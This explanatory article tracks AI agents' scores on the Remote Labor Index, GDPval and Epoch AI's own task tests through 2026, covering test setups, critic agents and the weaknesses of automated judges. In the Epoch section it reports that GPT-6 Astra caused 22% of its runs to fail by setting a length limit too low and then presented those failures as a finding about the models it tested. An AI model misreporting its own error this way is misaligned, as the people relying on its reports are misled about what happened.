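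| Reported | Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
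| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last column is calculated from the rates. Some new models did not raise the record. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scores 1.25% and GPT-5.2 at most 2.5%, no higher than Manus scored at the start.

Luck matters less at these score levels than it did in 2025. If the projects are again treated as a random sample, Fable 5.2's 99 passes give a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 48%, far above the other models' scores. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are one project apart, so their order isn't meaningful.

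Some reports give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, which DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026) dates to 1 July. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety found that the 22 missing projects were spread evenly across fields and difficulty levels, and calculated that Fable 5 would still score 14.6% if it failed them all. Both scores amount to 35 passes, out of 218 projects and 240 respectively. The current 15.8% would fit a completed run in which Fable 5 passed three of the last 22.

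### More time, money and software

In their February review, Brand and Burnham suspected under-elicitation, meaning that the test setup had made the models look weaker than they were. They pointed to the one-hour limit and to how little useful software the researchers had preinstalled. They also thought neither in-house scaffold suited the work. The virtual desktop ran Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so agents had to use less capable substitutes. The command-line scaffold led agents to favour the media generators that came with it. An agent making a video would usually call Google's Veo 3, so the result had Veo's faults, such as garbled lettering.

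The RLI team replied that it had since installed more software and considerably extended the time limit. It made these changes before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still passed only nine projects. This is some evidence that the first setup did not greatly understate what models could do, at least those of late 2025.

The makers changed much more for the July tests.

| | 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
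| Scaffold | Command line, virtual desktop or the company's own product | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with an added tool for operating a desktop |
| Software | Little installed in advance | Over 30 professional programs |
| Time limit per project | One hour by default on the virtual desktop | 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Review before submission | The agent checks its own work | A second agent criticises the work |

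The Center for AI Safety chose Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to developers, to keep the test close to how people use the models at work. It also gave agents an Nvidia A100 graphics processor for jobs such as rendering, and set each model to high reasoning effort. The desktop still ran Linux, with GIMP and FreeCAD instead of the programs Brand and Burnham had found missing.

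The second agent, a critic, may have mattered more than the higher spending limit, because the agents of 2025 had stopped long before they ran out of money. The Center found that agents tend to overrate their own output. In the new setup, the critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, and the worker revises until the critic accepts the work or the money runs out. This directly addresses the weakness that Mazeika and colleagues had blamed for many of the 2025 failures. The Center reports that the critic improved results, but not by how much.

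If every attempt by Fable 5 had used its full $150 limit, each acceptable deliverable would have cost about $950 ($150 / 0.158), more than the average project's price of $633. The true cost was lower, because the Center set the limits so that most projects would finish without reaching them. Anthropic has since priced Fable 5.2 a fifth lower per token than Fable 5.1.

### Separating the model from the setup

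The simplest way to measure the setup's effect would be to run an old model in the new setup. If Opus 4.6 still passed about ten projects with a critic, 24 hours and a better desktop, nearly all of the rise to Opus 4.8's 20 would be due to the model, but if it passed 18, most of the rise would be due to the setup. The Center reported no such run with its July results, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the model and how much from the setup.

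The comparisons that hold the model fixed are too small to show how much of the rise is due to better test setups. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.2 passed five projects on its default setting and six on medium effort. OpenAI's improvements to GPT-5's setup on GDPval added 5 percentage points, but GDPval uses different tasks and grading.

Comparing models within the July tests is more useful. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had the same scaffold, time limit and kind of critic, and Fable 5 passed 38 projects while Opus 4.8 passed 20. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but the Center raised it because the model costs more per token, so most of the difference in passes is probably due to the model. The setup could still have contributed to both scores, and it may help strong models more than weak ones, because a model gains little from a critic if it can't fix the faults the critic finds.

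The jump in November is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say on its product page who ran the agents, who graded the files, or how much time and money the agents had. It leaves the methods to a separate system card. All four scores match a whole number of passes out of 240, which suggests that the agents attempted all 240 projects. Because 230 of those projects are private, the test's makers were probably involved, and Scale Labs does the human grading for RLI. The 41.3% score is for high effort, which is not the model's top setting.

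Fable 5.1 passed only five more projects than Fable 5 did in July, so the November table does not seem to come from a much more generous test. If Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 come from the same setup, the rise from 43 passes to 99 is almost entirely due to the newer model.

Other results in the table make a large improvement plausible. Between the two versions, Anthropic's scores rose from 44.8% to 73.4% on a test of reading charts and from 27.6% to 64.9% on simulated robotics, but only from 61.5% to 66.1% on a test of office knowledge work. RLI depends heavily on seeing what is wrong with a picture or a 3D model, so better vision should help. Better vision can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra scored 71% on the same chart test but only half as much as Fable 5.2 on RLI.

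### Why people still grade the work

Changing the grader can move scores even more than changing the scaffold. To save on human grading, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens the AI's deliverable and the human professional's in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center calibrated the judge on four older models, Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had passed 3.3% of these models' work, and the Center adjusted a single threshold until the judge passed about the same share. It then applied the judge to two models it had not used for calibration.

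| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

If the judge graded all 240 projects, it passed 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables while human graders passed 15, so at least 28 of its passes were wrong by the human standard. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human graders did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. The judge could be useful for telling which of two models is better, but not for estimating how much freelance work either can do.

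The Center's explanation is that judging a project takes the same skills as doing one. For example, one client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from that model. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, misshapen 3D model that couldn't have produced the picture. To notice this, a judge has to open the model and look at its geometry, and AI agents are still poor at operating that kind of software.

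The calibration may also be part of the cause. Only 32 of the four older models' 960 deliverables passed, and the Center calibrated the judge to match that total, which it could do without passing the right 32. A threshold that works when nearly all the work is obviously bad may be much too low once more of it looks good.

Better work could also be harder for human evaluators to grade because its faults are less obvious. Brand and Burnham noted in February that neither RLI's makers nor OpenAI had said how many people graded each deliverable from models they added later.

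### GDPval over the same period

GDPval scores had much less room to rise. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of its comparisons with human work. That was already well past parity, since graders with a preference chose its work 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had a similar total, 71%, but with fewer wins (50%) and more ties (21%), so graders with a preference chose its work 63% of the time. Argus Report, a news site, reports a score of 83% for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, meaning the human's work won only about one comparison in six.

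A small part of the rise may come from the age of the tasks. Over half involve web research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% are written as if from a date that has now passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier once that period is over. But that is only about 11 of the 220 tasks, too few to account for a rise from 47.6% to 83%.

AI companies have also started to report other tests. Anthropic's November table includes RLI and several tests of business work, but not GDPval. When OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra, it included results on computer use. The model scored 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 test and took about 40 minutes per task, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

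Newer models also have scores on GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but these can't extend the original series. As Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* explains, it gives every model the same scaffold, with a command line and a web browser, and sets it the 220 public tasks. An AI judge then compares two models' deliverables without knowing which model made which, and the results become Elo ratings. The chance that model A beats model B is

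1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Only the difference between the ratings matters. A model rated 1,700 should beat one rated 1,500 about 76% of the time, and so should a model rated 1,200 against one rated 1,000. RLI's Elo scores include human work as a fixed point, but GDPval-AA leaves the human deliverables out. Its ratings can show that one model is better than another, but an expert could be above both of them or below both.

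### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested AI agents based on six models on five kinds of task that Epoch's own staff do, including graphic design and planning research. They graded the results against the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

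Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure because they would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of its runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 drew a chart too crowded to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch's house style.

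The 65% isn't comparable to Fable 5.1's 17.9% on RLI, because RLI gives no credit for a deliverable that meets only two-thirds of the brief. Epoch's selection of tasks also lowers the score. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will keep showing failures however much the models improve.

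*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on RLI. Hong and colleagues had found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones that call for judgment. RLI's projects are clearly defined, so Fable 5.2 could do well on many of them and still fall short in an office where it has to work out what people want.

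### From a case against hype to a case for urgency

When RLI appeared, people mostly cited it against claims that AI was about to take over jobs. The newsletter AiBL, for example, used the 2.5% result to argue that two years of announcements and investment had changed little, and that AI could help with many tasks but automate only a few.

By July 2026 the test's makers were using it to make nearly the opposite point. The Center for AI Safety called the new scores a concrete signal of how fast capable agents were advancing, and said the trend directly captured the progress of automation. "Directly" is too strong for the July results, because the Center had changed the models and the setup together. The Center was more careful about the work itself, and wrote that none of the three Fable 5 deliverables it displayed would be accepted as finished. Fable 5's engagement ring was much better than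 earlier AI attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude.

On 8 November 2026, a reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article still cited 2.5% as the best result on RLI, although Fable 5 had reached 15.8% four months earlier.
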